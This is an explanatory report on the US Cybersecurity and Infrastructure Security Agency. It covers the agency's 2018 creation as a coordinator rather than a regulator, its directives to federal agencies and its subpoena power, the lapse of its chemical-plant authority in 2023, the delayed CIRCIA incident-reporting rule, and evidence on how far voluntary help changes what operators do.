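# The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency: its limited powers and its political vulnerability

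## What is CISA, and why was it made a coordinator and not a regulator?

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), leads the civilian defence of American computer networks and critical infrastructure, meaning power, water, hospitals, telecommunications and other systems whose failure would seriously harm the country. Congress created it in November 2018. CISA can give security orders to other federal civilian agencies. It offers advice and help to the companies and local bodies that run most of the infrastructure, but they are generally free to refuse. Its work on elections later made it a political target, and in 2025 and 2026 it lost about a third of its staff.

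In an ordinary week, CISA's staff publish warnings about software flaws that attackers are using and about the methods of particular criminal groups. They scan the internet-facing systems of organisations that have signed up for the service and tell them what weaknesses they find. If intruders break into the network of a hospital or a water utility, CISA can help find them and restore the systems at no charge, provided the victim wants help.

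Much of the rest of CISA's work is conversation. *Next Steps in Critical Infrastructure Protection* is the transcript of an October 2021 event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. In it, Jen Easterly, who directed CISA from July 2021 to January 2025, said the agency's field staff included cybersecurity advisers, protective security advisers, chemical security inspectors and emergency communications specialists. She wanted more of them because the companies and local governments that CISA serves are out in the regions. A year later, in CSIS's *CISA Strategic Plan for 2023-2025*, she described a Slack channel where federal agencies and some 20 to 25 of the largest technology companies share what they see on their networks. CISA had also just published a list of about 40 basic precautions for businesses too small to run a full security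 programme. No law obliged a company to join the channel or adopt anything on the list.

### Who owns the infrastructure, and who looks after it

US policy treats a system as critical infrastructure if its loss would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024). The government groups these systems into 16 sectors. Easterly said that over 85 percent of critical infrastructure is in private hands, but gave no source. In the Department of Energy's *Perspectives on National Security Memorandum-22*, the official in charge of energy security said only that private companies own and operate "a large majority" of critical energy infrastructure. On either estimate, the government has to change what private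 managers do if it wants safer infrastructure.

Each sector has a sector risk management agency, a federal department that knows the industry and works with it on security. The Department of Energy covers energy, the Treasury covers finance, and the Department of Defense covers the companies that supply the military. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024) lists DHS as the agency for a mix of sectors, including chemicals, communications, dams, commercial buildings and critical manufacturing. CISA does this work for DHS. In 2022 Easterly counted eight sectors under CISA, plus the election infrastructure subsector. The 2018 law uses an older name for these departments, "sector-specific agencies". Freshfields, a law firm, traces the newer name to the defence authorisation act for 2021. It also found that the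 2024 memorandum moved no sector from one department to another.

If criminals encrypt an electricity company's computers and demand a ransom, the FBI investigates them. CISA helps the company remove them from its systems and looks for other companies with the same weakness, a job Congress named "asset response". The Department of Energy assesses how the attack affects the grid. The National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command can follow the attackers on foreign networks. The company still mostly decides whom to call, because the rule that will require operators to report serious incidents to CISA under a 2022 law is not yet in force.

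### From directorate to agency

CISA's predecessor was the National Protection and Programs Directorate, which DHS set up in 2007. Suzanne Spaulding, who led it until January 2017, said at a CSIS event in 2022 that the department had regarded it as a "headquarters component". She thought the directorate's name was terrible and this status was worse. A headquarters office supports the secretary, while an operational component, such as the Coast Guard or the Secret Service, runs its own missions in the field. Spaulding thought her staff were already doing operational work and that the department should recognise it. James Lewis of CSIS, who chaired the event, recalled briefing an early secretary of homeland security whose top five priorities did not include cybersecurity.

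She campaigned for standing, not for power over companies. Congress was reluctant to grant such power after the Senate blocked the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, a bill to set security standards for infrastructure operators. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, introduced the bill that did pass. In its report *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2017* (2017), the committee described the bill's purpose as a realignment, so that the directorate could better use "existing authorities". The committee approved the bill by voice vote without holding a hearing on it, though it had held one on the directorate's reorganisation in 2015. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, found that the bill would impose no mandates on private companies and have a negligible effect on the federal budget.

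The rest of the bill's passage was as quiet. The House debated it for forty minutes on 11 December 2017 and passed it by another voice vote, according to Bill Sponsor's timeline. The Senate passed it on 3 October 2018 by unanimous consent, which lets a measure pass without a vote if no senator objects, and the *Congressional Record* (2018) contains no debate on it. The House accepted the Senate's version by unanimous consent on 13 November. A single objection could have stopped it at that stage, as the trade blog Chemical Facility Security News (2018) pointed out at the time. President Trump signed the bill three days later.

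Most of the senators' additions to the bill were references to the sector-specific agencies, as Chemical Facility Security News noted in *Senate Amends and Passes HR 3359* (2018). Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, who chaired the Senate's energy committee, also added a clause protecting the role that a 2015 law had given to the Department of Energy. The new agency met almost no opposition, but other departments' allies in Congress made sure that it could not encroach on those departments. A bill that required anything of companies, or took anything from another department, would probably have had a harder time.

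### What the Act changed and what it left alone

The operative text of the *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018* begins by renaming the directorate CISA, effective on the day of enactment. The White House statement *President Donald J. Trump Signed H.R. 3359 into Law* (2018) likewise says the law "redesignates" an existing body. The House committee wanted a "standalone operational agency", which it expected to find recruiting easier. Congress gave CISA its own title in the Homeland Security Act but kept it within DHS, and its director reports to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

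CISA's director needs Senate confirmation, as did the under secretary who had run the directorate. Congress put the director in the under secretary's place on a list of officers appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, at the same pay level as the department's under secretaries. It also allowed the sitting under secretary, Christopher Krebs, to become CISA's first director without a new vote. The Act did not give the director a fixed term or protection from dismissal.

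The organisation changed more. Congress set up three divisions, for cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications, each under an assistant director. CISA also began with a narrower job than its predecessor, because Congress moved the office that manages biometric identity records to another part of DHS and told the Secretary to decide where the Federal Protective Service, which guards government buildings, should go.

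The Act did not change CISA's powers over private companies. Section 5 says that the Act gives the Secretary no new authorities, "including programmatic, regulatory, or enforcement authorities", and does not reduce any other federal agency's regulatory power. Section 6 authorises no additional money. Within these limits, the director is to "coordinate a national effort" to protect critical infrastructure and give technical assistance to owners and operators "upon request". The Secretary's responsibilities in this field, which CISA carries out, are largely to assess, recommend, consult and pass on information. If the Secretary needs information from a company, the Act provides for requesting it.

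CISA did inherit one regulatory programme, which set security standards for chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from and covered about 3,300 facilities in 2022. It also inherited the department's authority over the security of federal civilian networks, which allows it to issue binding directives.

### The case for a helper

Past political defeat partly explains why Congress made CISA the national defender of infrastructure but gave it no power over the people who run that infrastructure. There is also an argument for this design, which CISA's leaders often made.

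An attack on a private company leaves traces on that company's network, which the government cannot routinely see, and Easterly assumed in 2021 that Americans would not want it to. CISA's ability to warn other potential victims therefore depends largely on what companies report after they are attacked. John Katko, then the senior Republican on the House Committee on Homeland Security, guessed at the same CSIS event that CISA was told of 1 percent of attacks, "if that".

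A company under attack may keep quiet because it fears that customers and shareholders will find out, that someone will sue, or that a regulator will use its report as evidence for a fine. It need not fear a fine from an agency that has no power to punish, and the risk of publicity is lower if the agency removes the victim's name before warning others. Easterly compared the arrangement to a neighbourhood watch, where people want to know that a house on their street has been burgled and how the burglar got in. Katko, a former prosecutor, recalled that in his years on joint task forces the local police always had the best informants, because people who refused to talk to the FBI would talk to an officer they knew.

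Some companies were also already heavily regulated. Easterly, who came to CISA from the bank Morgan Stanley, remarked on how heavily the government regulated it. Such a company gains little from another regulator but may gain a good deal from an official it can speak to freely. Section 5 of the Act fits this reasoning, since it left every sector's regulator with its existing powers.

Easterly said in October 2021 that "CISA doesn't want to be a regulator", and in November 2022 that she had "no interest in being a regulatory agency". Krebs was less absolute. Mitchell (2021), in *CISA’s Easterly cautious on new regulatory authority*, reported a conversation between the two directors in which Krebs suggested that the government could impose limited requirements, such as incident reporting and response planning, without wrecking the partnership.

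The evidence that companies talk more readily to a helper comes mostly from people with a stake in the model. Lewis said that when his institute interviewed companies, CISA always came at the top of the list of agencies they wanted to talk to. That is some evidence, though he gave no numbers. The chemical programme is evidence against the claim. Easterly, whose staff enforced its standards, called the chemical industry "very close partners" and said that it welcomed them. Spaulding's impression was that this regulatory authority had coexisted with a mainly voluntary partnership. If both were right, a modest amount of regulation need not destroy trust.

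Voluntary cooperation had not brought in the reports either. Katko's 1 percent was a guess, but he made it six years after Congress passed the 2015 information-sharing law, which shields companies from liability when they share details of threats. He and Easterly both used the 2021 event to argue for mandatory incident reporting, while insisting that it should not be seen as regulation. By then, the main defenders of the voluntary model no longer relied on it to produce the reports it was supposed to deliver.

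### The objection that operators spend too little

Even if companies told CISA everything, they might still spend too little on security, because much of the harm from an attack falls on other people. Suppose a safeguard would cost a pipeline company $3 million a year and cut the expected losses from an attack by $10 million a year. Of those losses, $2 million would fall on the company and $8 million on the drivers, airlines and shops that go without fuel. The country as a whole would gain from the safeguard, but the company would lose $1 million a year by buying it.

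Economists call harm of this kind an externality. If a safeguard costs *C* and prevents an expected loss of *L*, and the operator bears a share *s* of that loss, a profit-seeking operator buys it only when *sL* is greater than *C*, although society gains whenever *L* is greater than *C*. CISA can correct an operator's estimate of *L* with a good warning and lower *C* with free scans and advice, but these tools don't change *s*. Fines and legal liability would raise *s*, and a binding standard would take the decision out of the operator's hands, but Congress withheld these powers from CISA.

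In 2021, officials had in mind the case of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company that shut down its main line that May after a ransomware attack. Katko observed that most Americans had never heard of the company until fuel ran short. It bothered him that its chief executive came to him afterwards with a list of everything the company had done to harden its systems since the attack. The list is consistent with two explanations that a single incident cannot distinguish. The company may have considered only its own losses when deciding how much to spend on security, or its managers may have misjudged the danger, in which case better advice might have been enough.

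Easterly had conceded much of the objection before she took office. At her confirmation hearing, she told senators that "voluntary standards are probably not getting the job done" at critical infrastructure companies, according to PubKGroup's *Biden’s Cyber-Director Nominees Testify at Senate Confirmation Hearing*. Her later remarks are consistent with this as long as another body writes the rules. The Biden administration moved in that direction with a 2024 memorandum. WaterISAC, a threat-sharing group for water utilities, noted that the memorandum put more weight on minimum security requirements, in line with a national strategy that recognised the limits of a voluntary approach. But leaving the rules to each sector's regulator works only where a sector has a regulator with authority over cybersecurity and the will to use it.

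Industry bodies have continued to resist. IT-ISAC, the technology companies' counterpart to WaterISAC, has argued in testimony that cooperation built on trust will solve the problem and top-down mandates will not. Spaulding and Easterly looked to the market for a middle way. Spaulding suggested that product reviewers rate new devices on security as well as features, so that buyers would begin to ask for it. This could help with consumer products, but much less with water utilities, whose customers have no other supplier. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, published in March 2026, reported that some of the partnerships drew little interest, while others appear to have helped lively professional communities grow.

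### What a "lead agency" leads

Officials often call CISA the lead agency for infrastructure security, which makes it sound more powerful than it is. A lead agency coordinates the work of others on a subject, but it can't necessarily give them orders. CISA coordinates security for both federal civilian networks and the 16 infrastructure sectors, but it can give orders, within limits, only for the federal networks.

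The 2018 Act did not clearly define CISA's job. The Institute for Security and Technology complained in its *IST Statement on President Biden's National Security Memorandum* that Congress had told the director to "coordinate a national effort" without specifying what this entailed, which left CISA's relationship with the sector risk management agencies uncertain. CISA's officials filled the gap with the title "national coordinator". Eric Goldstein, who ran its cybersecurity division, was already using it when he testified to Congress in April 2022 (Goldstein 2022).

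President Biden made the title official on 30 April 2024, in the memorandum known as NSM-22. According to the Congressional Research Service, he made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for coordination, acting through CISA's director as National Coordinator. Easterly told reporters in the White House's *Background Press Call on the National Security Memorandum* (2024) that CISA would work with the sector agencies, other departments, companies and state and local governments, develop guidance and provide risk assessments. She added that the role reinforced what was already in the 2018 statute.

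The memorandum's division of paperwork reflects CISA's relationship with the sector agencies fairly well. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver’s Seat Over Critical Infrastructure*, each sector agency writes the risk assessment and risk management plan for its own sector, and CISA coordinates with them to write the cross-sector assessment. CISA also compiles a confidential list of the organisations whose failure would do the most damage, with advice from the sector agencies. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* describes the agency's contribution to the sector plans as guidance and a "resource" for the departments that write them.

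Congress had already written the same idea into the qualifications for the post, in the defence authorisation act for 2021. The U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* requires a director to have at least five years' experience of fostering "coordination and collaboration" between government and the private sector. The requirement is sensible because the director has to get results by persuasion. Katko and Easterly both liked to call CISA the quarterback of the nation's cyber defence, but other agencies and companies don't have to follow its advice the way a team has to run a quarterback's plays. If the Department of Energy or a power company thinks the advice is wrong, the director can argue the point again, or take it to the Secretary or the White House.

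## What can CISA order, and whom?

CISA depends mostly on persuasion, but Congress has given it a few powers to compel. It can order federal civilian agencies to secure their computers, and it can make an internet provider reveal which customer owns a vulnerable device. Once a final rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is in force, it will also be able to demand incident reports from much of American industry. Until July 2023 it could punish chemical plants for poor security, the only one of these powers that let it make a private company protect itself better.

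| Power | Legal source | Who must obey | What CISA can demand | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding operational directive | 2014 federal information security law | Federal civilian agencies | Repairs, security settings, reports | CISA has no penalty; the White House budget office can use its control of agency money |
| Emergency directive | The same law, as amended in 2015 | Federal civilian agencies | Any lawful action to protect a threatened system | As above |
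| Administrative subpoena | Defence authorisation act for 2021 | Internet providers and similar companies | The identity of a vulnerable device's owner | The Justice Department can go to court |
| Chemical-facility standards | Laws of 2006 and 2014, lapsed July 2023 | High-risk chemical plants | A security plan and access for inspectors | Fines or closure, until the lapse |
| Incident reporting | CIRCIA (2022), not yet in force | Operators that the final rule will define | Reports of serious incidents and ransom payments | Request, subpoena, then court action |

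### Orders to federal agencies

CISA's broadest power to give orders covers the federal government's own computers and comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. It gives these orders through binding operational directives. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, such a directive is a "compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information from a known or reasonably suspected threat, weakness or risk. A directive can, for example, set a deadline for fixing a flaw or specify which incidents agencies must report.

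Congress added emergency directives in 2015. The U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* lets the Secretary of Homeland Security use one to order the head of an agency to take "any lawful action" on a system when a threat, flaw or incident puts the agency's information at substantial risk. The Secretary must give reasons, say how long the order will last and choose the least intrusive measure possible. CISA exercises both powers on the Secretary's behalf. In December 2020, after Russian hackers inserted malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' network-management software, CISA issued an emergency directive telling agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions.

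Neither kind of directive binds a state government, a bank or a power company. Congress also exempted national security systems, such as those that control weapons or serve intelligence work, and other systems vital to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A directive can affect a private contractor indirectly. If a company runs an agency's email, an emergency directive can cover that system, but the order goes to the head of the agency, who must get the contractor to comply.

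On civilian agencies' networks, CISA has more freedom to look for problems than to fix them. Since 2021 its staff have been able to hunt for intruders and weaknesses there without the agencies' permission or knowledge. But an agency must ask before CISA can take over its security programme or install tools that continuously monitor its systems. Congress made a narrow exception for imminent threats when a directive would probably work too slowly. The Secretary can then personally authorise the use of DHS's own tools for detecting and blocking intrusions, but must notify the agency first and tell Congress within seven days.

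If an agency ignores a directive, CISA can do little more than keep asking. Congress left enforcement to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending. OMB can restrict an agency's technology budget. It also writes the policies that directives carry out, and can revise or repeal a directive that departs from them. The Secretary exercises all of these powers subject to the president's direction. The force of CISA's orders to other agencies therefore depends on the White House's willingness to back them.

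### The cloud security directive

In December 2024 CISA issued directive 25-01, which gave agencies until June 2025 to adopt security settings for the cloud services they use for everyday business. CISA had developed the settings in response to the SolarWinds attack. One setting blocks outdated login methods, which often do not support a second proof of identity, so anyone with a stolen password can get in.

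Most agencies missed the deadline. The DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, found that 88 of 102 civilian agencies (86 percent) had not put all the mandatory settings in place, as Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*. In February 2026, eight months after the deadline, 78 agencies (76 percent) still fell short. The inspector general wrote that compliance "had not improved", although ten fewer agencies were failing by these counts. The gaps included basic precautions such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

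The inspector general blamed CISA's weak position, concluding that it "lacks the authority necessary to require full and timely implementation" of its directives. Agencies have a legal duty to obey the directives, but CISA has no way to punish them if they don't.

The figures may make compliance look worse than it is, because they count an agency as failing whether it missed one setting or most of them. Suppose a directive requires 50 settings and each agency has a 97 percent chance of adopting any given one, independently of the others. The chance that an agency adopts all 50 is 0.97 to the 50th power, or about 22 percent. More than three quarters of agencies could therefore fail even though agencies had adopted nearly all the settings. But even one missing setting would be serious if it was multifactor authentication, since an attacker needs only one way in.

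In an earlier audit, published in early 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, assessed several directives more favourably. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Finds DHS Directives Effective in Helping Federal Agencies Address Cyber Risks*, agencies responding to a 2015 directive on critical flaws had dealt with about 2,500 of 3,600 within 30 days. This 69 percent is a share of flaws, whereas the inspector general's figure is the share of agencies with a perfect score, so the two audits don't contradict each other. GAO also found that agencies' performance on the 30-day target had dropped by more than 20 percent in the latest year, and that DHS had finished only about half of the assessments of critical government systems it was supposed to make, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

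The power to punish agencies might not have made them comply with the cloud directive. OMB has the control over money that CISA lacks, and agencies miss its deadlines too. OMB told agencies to complete inventories of their networked devices by September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that two years after that date, 15 of the 22 agencies examined had an inventory and only seven met all of OMB's requirements. The agencies cited technical difficulties, limited resources and competing priorities. GAO put some of the blame on OMB, which had not issued updated guidance for the 2026 fiscal year. Cutting the budget of an agency that already lacks the money to comply would be counterproductive, and OMB's powers achieve little if OMB does not follow up.

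CISA and its outside supporters still consider directives useful. A directive reported in June 2026 would have agencies plan first against the most devastating attacks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says*). In October a coalition asked for another on federal operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and building systems (Starks, 2026, *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). Hackers had attacked such equipment in the water sector that summer. A directive could protect the controls in a federal hospital or laboratory, but it would not cover a town's waterworks.

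### Finding the owner of a vulnerable device

A CISA analyst scanning the internet may find a controller for industrial pumps that anyone can reach and that has a well-known flaw. The analyst can see the controller's network address but not who owns it. The internet provider knows, but the Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally forbids providers from giving customers' details to the government without a legal order. Congress therefore let CISA issue administrative subpoenas, which are legal demands that do not need a judge's prior approval, in the defence authorisation act for 2021.

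The subpoena power is narrow. According to CISA's *Subpoena Process*, analysts can seek a subpoena only if they have failed to identify the owner and have reason to believe the flaw relates to critical infrastructure. They cannot use the power for phones, home computers or home routers. They must assess the risk and coordinate each subpoena with the Justice Department. CISA can then demand only the customer's name and address, the type and length of service, and a telephone number or other subscriber identifier. If the provider refuses, the Justice Department can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.

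Once CISA has the owner's name, it has seven days to tell the owner about the flaw and the subpoena. The notice must include a statement that responding to CISA is voluntary. The owner could fix the problem in an afternoon, but it can also ignore the notice and leave the controller online. CISA has no power to compel the owner, only the internet provider, which doesn't control the pumps.

Easterly told a House hearing that the subpoena power was "a really, really important authority", according to SC Media's *Easterly details how CISA has used its subpoena power*. In a privacy review, CISA (2023) counted 70 subpoenas that its staff initiated in 2021, 47 of which it issued that year. It issued 122 in 2022, and its *CY2022 Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Year in Review* (2023) describes fairly fully what happened after they were issued.

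The 122 subpoenas concerned 544 devices. Of these, 118 were decoys set up to attract hackers or belonged to organisations outside critical infrastructure. CISA had received no answer about another 52 by the end of the year. It traced the remaining 374 to 162 critical infrastructure owners. Including cases left over from 2021, it notified 177 owners about 423 devices.

Of the 177 owners, 109 did not respond, 59 acknowledged the notice, and nine answered some notices but not others. When CISA checked again, 116 of the 423 devices, or 27 percent, seemed to have been dealt with because they no longer appeared on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment. CISA conceded that a device can disappear from Shodan for other reasons. CISA also had no comparison group of similar devices whose owners received no notice, so the notices may have caused fewer repairs than the 27 percent suggests.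 Still, a subpoena requires few resources, and some of those owners probably learned of a dangerous flaw they would otherwise have missed.

In September 2022, CISA moved the job of notifying owners from headquarters to its regional offices, whose staff know local companies, because it thought this would work better. It later reported significantly better response rates in 2023. The improvement would make sense if many owners had ignored the earlier notices because they came from strangers. But regional staff can't make an owner pay for a repair, even if the owner trusts them.

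### The chemical programme before and after July 2023

For almost five years, CISA could make private companies spend money on security through a programme it had inherited, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. Congress established the programme in 2006 and strengthened its legal basis in 2014, setting an expiry date both times.

Any company that held more than a set amount of one of roughly 300 listed chemicals had to tell CISA. If CISA judged a site high-risk, the company had to write a security plan that met up to 18 standards, covering fences, deliveries, cybersecurity and background checks, among other things. Congress had barred officials from rejecting a plan merely because it lacked a particular measure. For example, a plant could hire guards instead of installing cameras if the guards met the standard.

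On 27 July 2023, a CISA inspector could enter a high-risk chemical plant, check its defences against the plan CISA had approved and examine its records. If the inspector found a gap, CISA could order the company to close it by a set date. A company that disobeyed faced a fine for each day of delay, and CISA could eventually order the plant to stop operating. The company also had to arrange terrorism checks on people who worked near the dangerous chemicals.

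The authority lapsed on 28 July. CISA could no longer inspect plants against their plans, fine anyone for what inspectors had already found, run the terrorism checks or require companies to report their chemicals. Staff could still visit plants that invited them, and CISA offered free assessments and advice through a voluntary programme called ChemLock. It urged companies to keep their defences in place. Other federal rules on chemical safety remained in force, but they mostly concern accidents.

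The programme lapsed even though the House had voted 409 to 1 on 25 July to extend it. In the Senate, supporters tried to pass the extension by unanimous consent, as the Senate had passed the 2018 Act, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Temporary programmes are especially vulnerable to such objections because an opponent only has to delay a vote until the programme expires.

Supporters' attempts to revive the programme stalled, and it had apparently not returned by late 2026. On 10 November, Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA, whereas the chemical standards had required plants to report theirs. The plants may well have kept the fences and cameras they had already paid for, but they have less reason to replace this equipment when it wears out,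 and CISA can no longer send anyone to check.

### Incident reporting under CIRCIA

CIRCIA requires companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, but it does not require them to secure their systems. Congress passed it in March 2022, after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks had shown how much the government depended on victims to come forward voluntarily. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the fear that it would lead to attacks on American infrastructure, added to the urgency, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

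The U.S. Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents* will give an operator 72 hours to report a serious incident after it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. If a private hospital group realised at noon on a Monday that ransomware had disabled its patient records, it would have to tell CISA by noon on Thursday. If it paid the criminals at noon the following Monday, it would have to report the payment by noon on Tuesday. It would also have to keep CISA informed of important new facts until it had resolved the incident.

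In its report, the hospital group would describe the affected systems, the flaws the attackers used and the defences in place, as far as it knew them. Its report on the ransom would give the amount, the type of currency and the payment instructions. CISA has to review each report immediately for signs of a continuing threat and pass on useful warnings without naming the victim.

If the group doesn't report the attack and CISA learns of it from a newspaper, CISA's director can ask the group what happened. The U.S. Code gives the group 72 hours to answer. If it sends no answer or an inadequate one, the director can issue a subpoena, a decision the director may not delegate. If the group ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the case to the Attorney General, who can sue in federal court, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Congress set no fine for failing to report,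 but it told CISA to cover other remedies in the rule, including barring companies from federal contracts.

Congress also gave companies a reason to report promptly. No federal, state or local regulator may take action against a company using information obtained solely from its report to CISA, unless the regulator accepts such reports in place of those it requires itself. The same protection covers voluntary reports and answers to the director's first request for information. It does not cover information handed over under subpoena, which the director can pass to prosecutors or the relevant regulator if it suggests a crime or a breach of regulations. A company that fears enforcement is therefore safer reporting early than waiting for CISA to find out, provided its lawyers are confident that the protection will hold.

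These enforcement steps do not apply to state, local, tribal or territorial governments. Cities and counties own many American water utilities. If the final rule covers those utilities, they will be required to report, but CISA will not be able to enforce the requirement.

### Industry's objections and the case for the rule

The statute leaves CISA to decide which operators and incidents the duty covers. In April 2024, CISA proposed a rule that would apply to any organisation in the 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business, and to smaller ones that meet criteria specific to their sector. CISA estimated that the rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that numerous speakers at CISA's June 2026 meetings asked it to narrow the criteria, and many wanted it to drop the size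 test altogether.

Critics of the size criterion had a reasonable point. Congress told CISA to choose operators according to the damage an attack on them could do, how likely they are to be targets and how far a breach could disrupt infrastructure. A company's size is at best a rough guide to these. Commercial buildings are one of the 16 sectors, so a large hotel chain could be covered. The duty would extend to a serious attack on its payroll system, because the affected system need not itself be critical infrastructure.

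Several speakers warned that the proposed definition of an incident would overwhelm CISA with reports of little value. If one in ten covered organisations had a reportable incident in a year, CISA would receive at least 30,000 reports, or more than 80 a day. It would have to review each one immediately, with a staff that has shrunk. The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, but even a much lower rate would give CISA many reports to review.

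Companies also complained about having to report the same attack several times. A publicly traded hospital group may already have to report a breach under federal health privacy law and disclose it to investors under Securities and Exchange Commission rules. Congress foresaw this and exempted companies that must send another federal agency substantially similar information in a similar time, as long as that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. But CISA identified no existing requirement in its proposal that would qualify. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Fein and colleagues suspected that any real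 harmonisation would be limited.

Some speakers worried about how CISA would handle so much sensitive material in one place. A collection of reports on companies' network designs, defences and unrepaired weaknesses would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. An intruder had already broken into one CISA system in January 2024, the online system through which chemical plants had submitted their security plans. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data.

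CISA's officials did not commit to changes at the June meetings. When speakers asked for a narrower rule, officials often asked them for exact wording or objective criteria. Some speakers said the 72-hour limit, which comes from the statute, was too short. Officials replied that a company could send what it knew and add the rest later. This addresses part of the complaint, but not the burden on staff who are trying to restore a hospital's computers.

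The case for the rule is that one victim's report helps protect others. A victim sees only its own attack, but an agency that hears from fifty victims can notice that the same group used the same flaw each time and warn the next fifty targets. Mascellino reported that Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said in November 2026 that "one organization's detection is another's protection". Since most of that benefit goes to strangers, as it does with spending on security, voluntary reporting will always bring in too few reports.

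The argument supports compulsory reporting, but it does not show how many organisations should have to report. Reports from pipelines and hospitals are more useful to CISA than the same number from hotel payroll departments. A rule that at first covered only the operators whose failure would do the most harm would capture much of the benefit and leave CISA's staff with fewer reports to read. Congress authorised CISA to amend the rule, so CISA could widen it later. However, attackers often try their methods on less important companies first, and a narrow rule would miss some of those early signs.

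### The missed dates

Congress gave CISA two years to propose a cyber incident reporting rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, so the final version was due in October 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025) reported that by September 2025 the government had moved the expected date to May 2026.

CISA then decided to consult industry again. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), attributed the extra time to the strength of the opposition. In February 2026, CISA (2026) scheduled online meetings for different sectors in March and two general sessions on 31 March and 2 April. A lapse in DHS's funding delayed the meetings until June. In July the government named September as the new target.

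September also passed without a published rule. On 1 October 2026, CISA sent the final rule to OMB, which reviews major regulations before agencies publish them. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, published five days later, advised companies to request meetings with OMB quickly because it has often cleared rules within a few weeks. The government had not released the text, so companies would have to lobby against a rule they had not seen.

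The rule was still pending on 10 November. Its review can take up to 90 days, until 30 December. Operators will not have to report as soon as the rule is published, because Congress provided that the duty begins on the dates the rule sets.

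## Does voluntary help change what private operators do?

With the chemical programme gone and the reporting rule still pending, CISA has to rely mostly on free help and advice to change how private operators behave. The available figures suggest that operators act on some of it, but less often than the federal agencies that CISA can give orders to. Most of the figures come from organisations that signed up for CISA's help or bought a security company's product. These organisations are probably more careful than average, and few of the figures cover the small utilities that need help most.

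| Form of help | Who was measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of exploited flaws | Federal agencies, in a 2024 study | Organisations worldwide that need not obey the deadlines | Agencies repaired 63% more flaws on time |
| Free scanning | Operators enrolled from 2022 to 2024 | Enrolled operators two years earlier | Average repair time fell from 60 to 30 days |
| Warnings of flaws that ransomware gangs use | Owners of 1,754 devices, 2023 | Nobody | Owners fixed, shielded or disconnected 852 devices |
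| Performance goals | The same enrolled operators | Enrolled operators two years earlier | Progress on six goals |
| Secure by Design pledge | Software makers that signed | Nobody | Companies describe their own progress |
| Help with industrial control systems | 13 organisations that GAO consulted, 2024 | Nobody | 12 described good experiences, seven described bad ones |

### A public list of flaws under attack

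In November 2021, CISA began publishing the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of software flaws that attackers are already using. CISA adds a flaw only if it has evidence of an attack and owners can do something about the flaw, such as installing an update. Tens of thousands of new flaws come to light each year and attackers use only a few percent of them, so overworked security teams can use the list to decide what to fix first. A binding directive requires federal civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a deadline, but using the list is voluntary for everyone else.

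This difference allows a rough test of whether orders work better than advice. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used data on more than a million organisations worldwide from Bitsight, a company that scans the whole internet. The scans could detect about a fifth of the flaws on the list. Federal agencies repaired 63 percent more of these flaws by CISA's deadline than other organisations.

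Agencies met the deadline for 53.6 percent of the critical flaws that CISA wanted repaired within a week, and other organisations did so for 34.2 percent. The gap is 19 percentage points, but it can sound much larger when reported as a ratio, because the agencies' rate is 57 percent higher. Even though they were under orders, agencies missed the deadline for 46.4 percent of these flaws.

CISA's orders probably do not account for all 194 extra repairs. The comparison group includes foreign firms that may never have heard of CISA. Larger organisations also repaired listed flaws faster, and the main federal departments are very large. Agencies get help from CISA as well as orders, and in GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), 22 of 23 said that its network-monitoring programme had helped them reduce known flaws and insecure settings. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security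 Patches Based on Risk* pointed out that the 2021 directive did not penalise agencies that missed deadlines, so fear of punishment is an unlikely explanation.

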